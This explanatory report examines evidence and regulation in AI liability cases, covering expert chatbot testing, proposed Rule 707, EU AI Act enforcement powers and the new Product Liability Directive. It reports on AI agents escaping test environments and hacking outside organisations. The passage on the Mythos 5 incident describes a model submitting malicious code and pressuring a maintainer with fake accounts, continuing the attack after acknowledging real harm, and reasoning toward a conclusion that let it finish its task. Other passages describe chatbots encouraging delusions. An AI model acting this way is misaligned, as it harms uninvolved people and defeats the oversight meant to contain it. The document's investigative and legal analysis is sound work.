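In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in New York, poor record-keeping counted against an expert witness. He had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of an investment loss, but he could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The judge entered a simple investment question into Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. He found the expert's figures unreliable, partly for other reasons.

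An expert who tests a chatbot can avoid most of that trouble by saving the following.

| Record | What the other side can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, with any system prompt and earlier messages | Whether the wording invited the harmful reply |
| The date and time of each request | Whether the developer updated the model during the test |
| The model version, and whether the expert used the app or the API | Whether the injured person used the same system |
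| Settings such as temperature, memory and web search | Whether unusual settings produced the result |
| Every output, including refusals and error messages | How many replies were harmless |
| The grading rules and each grader's marks | Whether other graders would count the same failures |

A repeat test will rarely produce the same replies, so the two sides have to compare failure rates. If the true rate is 3%, two independent runs of 1,000 prompts will usually differ by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, so a developer whose own run gave 2% would not have refuted an expert who found 3%.

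Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat the test without the developer's help, but they can still grade the saved replies again.

### Market harm in the copyright cases

The authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* lost in June 2025 mainly because they lacked evidence that training on their books had hurt the market for those books. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models could not reproduce enough of the books to replace them, since even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words. The authors also said they had lost licence fees for AI training, but he held that fair use law does not count that loss.

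Chhabria thought the third theory, market dilution, could win many such cases. It holds that a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that readers buy fewer of the originals. But the authors had barely raised it and had no meaningful evidence for it, while Meta had an expert's analysis that found no effect on sales of their books. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but the authors still needed some evidence to create a dispute for a jury. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling on the record these 13 authors had made, not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general.

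Authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York tried to rely on a paper by one of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty, "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books". On October 6, 2026, Judge Stein barred them from relying on it and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had told the court four days earlier that they would no longer rely on the paper. Stein granted the companies' motion "without opposition" in a single paragraph, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

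The companies had alleged that the authors' lawyers funded the paper. The authors and the researchers denied it under oath. Stein did not decide who was right, and he did not rule on any other evidence of market harm. The order therefore does not indicate whether a dilution study can satisfy Rule 702, but it left the authors with less evidence while the two sides were still briefing summary judgment. Their final briefs were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

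A better study would need a comparison group. Suppose sales of human-written romance novels fell 12% after AI-written ones filled online shops, while sales of a kind of book that AI writes badly fell 4%. If sales of the two had moved together before, an expert might attribute the eight-point difference to AI. The expert would still have to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other companies' models. OpenAI could also argue that a model trained without the plaintiffs' books would have produced just as many romances. Some judges may reject the theory even if the data are good. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

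### Experts caught out by AI

Several experts have damaged their own side's case by using AI carelessly. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, filed a declaration supporting the company's proposed sample of Claude's records. It cited a real article from a statistics journal under the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers said they had asked Claude to format the reference and had missed its mistakes when checking. Judge van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation in May 2025 and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

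Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, fared worse as an expert for Minnesota, which had hired him to defend its law against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI). His declaration cited two articles that did not exist, because he had used GPT-4o to help draft it. In January 2025 a federal judge excluded the entire declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes the problem at a later trial, where a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

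None of these errors showed that the expert's main conclusion was wrong. Chen's statistical point, for example, did not depend on the authors' names. But judges and jurors can recognise a false citation much more easily than a bad confidence interval. An expert who failed to check a chatbot's work will also have trouble criticising a developer for the same failure.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, a technician might print a program's conclusion and testify only that they ran the program. Daily Journal's *You Can't Cross-Examine a Machine* reports that litigants increasingly use AI this way, including to judge whether two works are similar enough for a copyright claim.

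In August 2025 the federal committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. As quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department objected that the proposed rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs'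 lawyers, warned that the term "machine-generated" would cover routine material such as GPS data and electronic health records. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported the rule, telling the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, the Justice Department's objection is weak, because a rule that could apply to such evidence is of little use if judges do not apply it.

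On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It had prepared a new version that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee wanted to hear from technical specialists before asking for public comment again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would take more than three years for any version to take effect.

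The committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). The committee has a separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine. The draft would cover an AI-generated screenshot of a chat, but not one that somebody faked by editing the text in a browser. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a dispute over AI-fabricated evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

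The committee has adopted neither rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials that autumn as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. For now, federal judges can consult the non-binding *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, added a chapter on AI.

### When one model grades another

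Rule 707 would not affect most of a chatbot transcript, because a family offers ChatGPT's replies to prove what the user read, and the replies don't have to be reliable for that. The rule could affect moderation scores. If a claimant in federal court offered a score of 90% as proof that a message showed suicidal intent, the score would substitute for a psychiatrist's opinion. It probably would not if the claimant offered it only to show that the company had a warning.

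The rule could also matter when an AI model grades a chatbot's replies. If a paralegal presented the grades in a spreadsheet, Rule 707 would require proof that the grader was reliable. If an expert presented them, Rule 702 already requires that proof. When harmful replies are rare, even a grader with a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 288 replies, of which 198 are false alarms.

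An expert who has measured the grader's errors on replies that people have marked can correct the count:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%, which is right. If the false alarm rate were really 2.5%, the same 288 flags would imply a true rate of only about 0.4%. For a rare failure, it is usually better to have people check every reply the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

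The committee's draft note on Rule 707 lists other factors for a judge to consider, which are useful for assessing any AI grader. Furman includes whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opponent has access to it, what records it keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output. A claimant who used Claude to grade ChatGPT would be relying on a second closed model, and OpenAI could make the same complaints about Claude that claimants make about ChatGPT. A grader with downloadable weights avoids much of this problem, because OpenAI could run the same version itself.

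According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can show a low error rate through validation studies. The same standard would apply to a developer that offered its own model's classification of a conversation as safe. Judges would need to ask who wrote the validation studies, as the DNA cases showed.

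### Finding and paying an independent expert

The computing for a chatbot test may cost less than an hour of the expert's time. An expert who charged $600 an hour and spent 250 hours designing the test, supervising the graders, writing a report and answering the other side's questions under oath would cost $150,000, and the family needs other experts too. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings often advance such costs, but ethics rules in most states forbid paying experts a share, so the expert's fee is owed even if the case fails.

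Coordinated cases can share the expense of testing the model or of an expert opinion on general causation. A $150,000 expense split among the 33 suits in San Francisco would be about $4,500 each. Each family still needs its own expert on the person who died. A claimant without an expert can lose partly for that reason, as Mark Walters did against OpenAI.

Even well-funded outsiders face a shortage of experts who know how these models work and have no ties to the companies that make them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Some who stayed in universities depend on companies for research money or computing power, and may hope to work for one later.

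A tie to a company rarely disqualifies an expert. The other side raises it in cross-examination, and jurors decide how much it matters. Chen worked for the defendant, and van Keulen still considered most of her declaration. But ties can keep an expert from seeing confidential evidence. Under the model protective order that the federal court in northern California offers for highly sensitive cases, a party must disclose who has paid its expert over the previous five years. The developer can then object before the expert sees anything confidential. A researcher who has advised a rival AI company may face such an objection, and one who has advised the defendant may be unable to take the case at all.

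Some European courts reduce the problem by choosing the expert themselves. German judges usually appoint one in a civil case, and the parties can challenge the expert for bias. In France, before suing, a claimant can ask a judge to appoint an expert to gather evidence. English courts mostly leave the choice to the parties, but an expert needs the court's permission to give evidence and owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client. The judge can also order both sides to share a single expert.

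American federal judges can appoint experts too, under Rule 706, but seldom do. Judge Alsup did so in *Oracle v. Google*, a software copyright dispute, when he chose the economist James Kearl to assess damages independently. In a case about a chatbot, a developer that would not let the claimant's expert examine its model's weights might let a court-appointed expert do so on its premises. The judge would still have to find a qualified person whom both sides trusted. Jurors might also defer too readily to that person, so the claimant would want its own adviser to check the expert's work.

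## What regulators can demand that private plaintiffs cannot

A family suing OpenAI usually has to get past the pleading stage before its expert can examine anything on the company's premises. The European Commission can demand a model's weights without suing, and American regulators can demand documents while still deciding whether a company broke the law.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American ones, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

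Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must supply, and the deadline. Unlike a private claimant, the Commission doesn't have to show that the model injured anyone.

If those answers are insufficient, the AI Office can use the European Commission's Article 92 power to evaluate the model, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm). The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work.

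The Commission set out the details of its powers in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It can ask for the model's weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. An outsider testing the model through an ordinary account doesn't have this protection.

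The AI Office can then order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In an emergency, the Commission can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The same limit applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incomplete information or refuses access to a model. In the Florida crash case, by contrast, the judge made Tesla pay only what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data Tesla had said it didn't have.

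American claimants can question a developer's employees under oath, a power the AI Act doesn't give the Commission. The Act also doesn't let the Commission search a developer's offices, although the Commission can do so in competition cases.

The Act is also poorly suited to cases about a single death. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the extra duties on the most advanced models concern large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Commission could ask how OpenAI tests for manipulation of vulnerable users, but it would not determine why Adam Raine died.

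### Agents that broke out of their tests

The Commission's first big inquiry concerns hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. EU officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, Euronext reported.

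By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

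Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. Some lawyers therefore say the Commission has no authority over the tests. If they are right, the companies could also challenge the Commission's requests for documents about the tests, because it may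 ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act.

The Commission's best answer depends on whether the model was already on sale in the EU. If it was, its developer had a duty to assess and reduce its risks, and a test that let the model attack strangers could be evidence of a poor assessment. That argument is weaker for a prototype. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but it defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

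The dates also help the companies, because the incidents took place before the Commission gained its power to impose fines on August 2, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that weak safeguards had continued after that date, or that a company had given it incomplete answers in October.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets some outsiders obtain a company's internal data without a lawsuit. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Academics and other researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks. If the regulator approves, it orders the company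 to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the order if disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security.

Whether researchers can get data about a chatbot this way depends on how people use it. Grok posts images on X, which the Commission designated in 2023, so researchers have a good argument for access to data about those images. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A separate chatbot app is harder to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation. Even if ChatGPT counts as a search engine when it searches the web, OpenAI could argue that a conversation about suicide involves no search.

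Researchers must publish their results free of charge, so a claimant could use them. A published study could supply the failure rate among real users, which outside testers can't measure. It would not give a family the missing messages from one account, and an expert working for that family might not meet the independence requirement.

### Investigative demands in the United States

State consumer protection laws generally let the state's attorney general demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before suing. The attorney general issues a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, depending on the state, and the company can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside.

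Courts require much less of a regulator seeking information than of a private plaintiff. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to confirm that nobody is breaking the law. Its demand must fall within its authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. State courts apply similar tests. An attorney general can therefore ask for all of a developer's tests on suicidal users without first alleging what the tests showed. This largely avoids the private plaintiff's problem of having to allege facts before getting access to the documents that contain them.

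Investigators can abuse their power to demand records, and courts sometimes stop them. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking Texas's demand for records from Media Matters, a group that had published research critical of X. The court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also issue civil investigative demands. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents.

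Companies' answers to an FTC study could show that one company runs a safety test its competitors skip, which would help a claimant argue that a safer design was feasible. But the FTC is not allowed to publish trade secrets, and its reports on these studies often combine companies' answers so readers can't tell which company gave which answer.

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would go further by creating a Commerce Department regulator for advanced AI with power to block dangerous models. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers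 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule could help a company hacked by an escaped agent, but probably not the Raines, because Adam was a user, not a third party.

### Proving deception instead of a death

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

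Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot always directs people in crisis to help. Its records contain 50,000 conversations with such people, and in 1,000 of them the chatbot never mentioned help. A state can use those records to prove that the advertisement was false, without identifying any of the 1,000 people or finding out what happened to them. A family suing over a child's death would have to show that the child was one of the 1,000 and that the missing referral was a substantial factor in the death.

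The private claimants who blame ChatGPT for the shooting at Florida State University must also prove that OpenAI owed the victims a duty and that the chatbot's replies contributed to what the gunman did. Florida would not have to prove either of these things on a deception claim.

A state still has to identify a statement specific enough to be false. OpenAI can argue that "safe" is a vague word that nobody takes as a guarantee, and that it warned users about mistakes. It also publicly admitted in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which makes it harder to claim that it hid the problem after that. The states' best evidence may therefore concern what OpenAI told the public before the admission and what its own tests had shown by then.

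States can also sue over unfair practices. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The state needs evidence of causation, but studies of many users could be enough because it can rely on likely injuries. If the state also wants compensation for particular families, it will need evidence about each of them.

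The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In the example, the maximum would be $10 million if the court counted each of the 1,000 failed conversations, but $10,000 if it treated the advertisement as one violation.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers rather than by compulsion, but it has shown how much an investigator can learn from a full recording of a failure and access to the model that produced it.

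On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test in which models had to solve a hacking challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79. Mythos 5's rate was therefore 21% (95% interval roughly 10% to 36%). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concluded that no harm resulted.

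During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", which suggested that it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing the information the model had.

During long tasks, software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The investigators took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

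If the mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After about four additions, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every run the investigators observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

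These results are much better evidence of cause than the original transcript because the investigators changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The model's mistaken belief was not necessary for the attack, and a clear prohibition would probably have prevented most such attacks. But with only 25 runs, the attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though a human programmer who used Claude would have one too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the investigators found were for the maintainer being simulated, which suggests that the model was reasoning towards a conclusion that let it finish the task. An outsider would struggle to repeat this analysis, since developers of closed models usually show customers at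 most a summary of a model's reasoning.

The replay could not show why training had produced a model that behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues write that explaining this would take detailed information about the training process. The replays were also simulations, and the investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it too often recognised that they were simulated. AISI was investigating an accident in its own laboratory, where it had deliberately left the internet connected and the safeguards off, and it worked closely with Anthropic, whose model was at fault. Both organisations had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, so it helps that AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

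An expert for the Raines could use the same method on the conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly told Adam not to leave a sign of his plan. With the preserved model and the original system prompt, the expert could rerun the conversation from just before that reply, 200 times with the details the memory feature had saved and 200 times without them. If the harmful reply appeared in 60 of the first set and 10 of the second, the memory feature would be a likely cause. The experiment would not show how Adam would have responded to a different reply.

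### Staff and company searches

The AI Office has the legal power to do this kind of work but may not have enough staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few independent experts can evaluate the most advanced ones. However, the European Commission says it has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts and can appoint its members directly to evaluate a model.

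Regulators have so few staff that they depend on companies to search their own records, and even a willing company can miss something. Anthropic found its three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it discovered a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

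If a regulator had asked Anthropic for a list in July, the company would have given an honest but incorrect answer. Anthropic's preparations to show its records to an outsider exposed the error. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by asking how a company chose which records to search and by checking a random sample of the records it excluded.

### Whether the findings reach private plaintiffs

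Regulators keep most of what they collect secret. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. If the Commission accuses a developer of a breach, the developer's outside lawyers and experts can read most of the file, but an injured person has no such right. American investigators' files are also often exempt from public records laws, at least while an investigation is open.

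In American discovery, claimants can ask a company for everything it gave a regulator, possibly including OpenAI's replies to the Commission. Some judges readily grant such requests because the burden is small when the company has already found and copied the files. Others require the claimant to show that each kind of document is relevant to the private case. If a state's case goes to trial, documents shown to the jury usually become public, as Meta's internal messages did in New Mexico.

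A regulator's conclusions can also help private plaintiffs. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) lets civil juries see the factual findings of a legally authorised government investigation, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. A court judgment for the regulator can help even more. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the federal securities regulator had already proved in court that a company's statement to shareholders was misleading, and the Supreme Court held that shareholders suing separately did not have to prove it again.

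If the states proved that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, families might be able to use the judgment the same way. They would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death. A settlement would help them less, because companies rarely admit wrongdoing when they settle and a court that approves the deal usually doesn't rule on the disputed facts.

In Europe, a national court hearing a damages claim can't contradict a Commission decision that a company broke competition law. The AI Act contains no such rule, so a national court could weigh for itself the evidence of a decision against OpenAI or Anthropic under the Act. Such a decision might count for more under the EU's new product liability rules.

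## Legal presumptions that stand in for missing evidence

If an AI model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) can require a court to presume that the model was defective. The developer then loses on that point unless it proves otherwise, even if the claimant has never seen the company's files. The directive, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985.

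### What the directive covers

Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 directive applied to software. The new directive lists software as a product and covers software that a business gives away. It applies however the supplier delivers the software (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), so a developer could not avoid it by calling its chatbot an online service, as OpenAI is trying to do in California. Liability under the new directive is strict.

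A developer could still argue that the chatbot's words, not its software, caused the harm. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court applied the same idea in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a severe skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user could answer that the chatbot's software produced the harmful words, whereas the newspaper only printed what a columnist had written. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

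Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Someone who becomes psychotic can also recover lost wages. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a customer whose AI agent makes a bad trade can't recover the money under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover a job applicant who suffers discrimination or a novelist whose book a developer copied. All three have to rely on other laws.

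The directive covers products first put on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The old law still applies to a model released in November 2026, even if it injures someone in 2028. A major update might change that, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. If a chatbot changes every few weeks, the parties could argue at length about which update was substantial.

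Each member state must write the directive into national law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Dutch government was still answering a parliamentary committee's questions in September, in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

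The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A claimant in a country that missed the deadline would have to use existing national law, which judges must interpret, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive. The claimant might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

### A claim in a German court

Suppose a developer launches a chatbot in January 2027. A 24-year-old student in Cologne uses it for hours a day, and it repeatedly agrees with her that her flatmates are poisoning her food. In March, doctors diagnose her with psychosis. She sues, and Article 15 prevents the developer from using its terms of service to exclude liability.

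The claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Her medical records prove the damage. For the defect and the causal link, she has her exported chats and an expert who re-sent one of the conversations to the chatbot 200 times. The chatbot agreed about the poison in 24 of the replies.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The student asks for the company's pre-release tests on delusional users. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, much as an American judge would. The judge can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which would help with chat logs whose fields nobody has documented.

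American plaintiffs already have broad discovery, but this is a big change for much of Europe. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's existing rules. The firm also warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A safety test ordered by a developer's legal department might therefore come out in a European case, though it would stay secret in an American one.

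A claimant still needs some evidence to obtain disclosure. The student can show that her claim is plausible because she has her chats. If the developer had deleted them, her claim might fail before the judge ordered any disclosure.

Article 10 then offers her five presumptions.

| What she has to show | What the court presumes | How it might apply to her |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect | It refuses to produce its tests |
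| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The chatbot broke the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, if that counts as a safety rule |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Difficult, because a fluent reply looks like normal operation |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Doubtful, because research on chatbots and psychosis is thin |
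| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Probably her best route if the developer cooperates |

The first presumption doesn't require bad faith. It applies even if a company withholds its tests because it honestly believes they are too sensitive to hand over. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never tested its chatbot on delusional users has no such tests to disclose, so companies still have some reason not to test, as in the Workday case.

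The last presumption was written with cases like hers in mind. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity and does not require a claimant to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The meaning of "likely" is less clear. In a country where a civil claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not, the presumption helps only if "likely" means less than that. German judges normally have to be personally convinced, so the presumption could help the student even if "likely" means more than 50%. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

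The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It might show that users given this version of the chatbot developed no more signs of delusion than similar users given a more cautious one. It can also ask the court for the student's medical history, because Article 9 lets defendants seek evidence too. If she had a psychotic episode in 2025 after stopping her medication, the presumed causal link becomes much weaker.

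Even if the presumptions stand, the developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That would be hard to argue in 2027 about a danger that OpenAI published figures on in 2025, and Finland doesn't allow this defence. The court can also reduce the award if the student was at fault, but not because a friend who saw the messages failed to act. Since the developer controls its updates, it can't avoid liability by proving that an update introduced the defect after launch.

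### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which a Council of the EU document describes as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. It would have helped some people whom the product directive leaves out, such as a rejected job applicant suing an employer that used a biased hiring model.

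It would have let a court order disclosure about a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes hiring tools, even before the injured person sued. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. For example, if an applicant proved that the employer had ignored instructions to monitor the model for bias, the court could have presumed that this failure led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that the low score cost her the job.

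The proposal would have done less for a family like the Raines. General chatbots are not usually high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. A judge would have presumed a link between the developer's carelessness and the chatbot's reply only after finding that link excessively difficult to prove. The family would still have had to prove that the reply contributed to the death.

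In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a European Parliament debate on October 22, 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its maker liable. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Stanciuc adds that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

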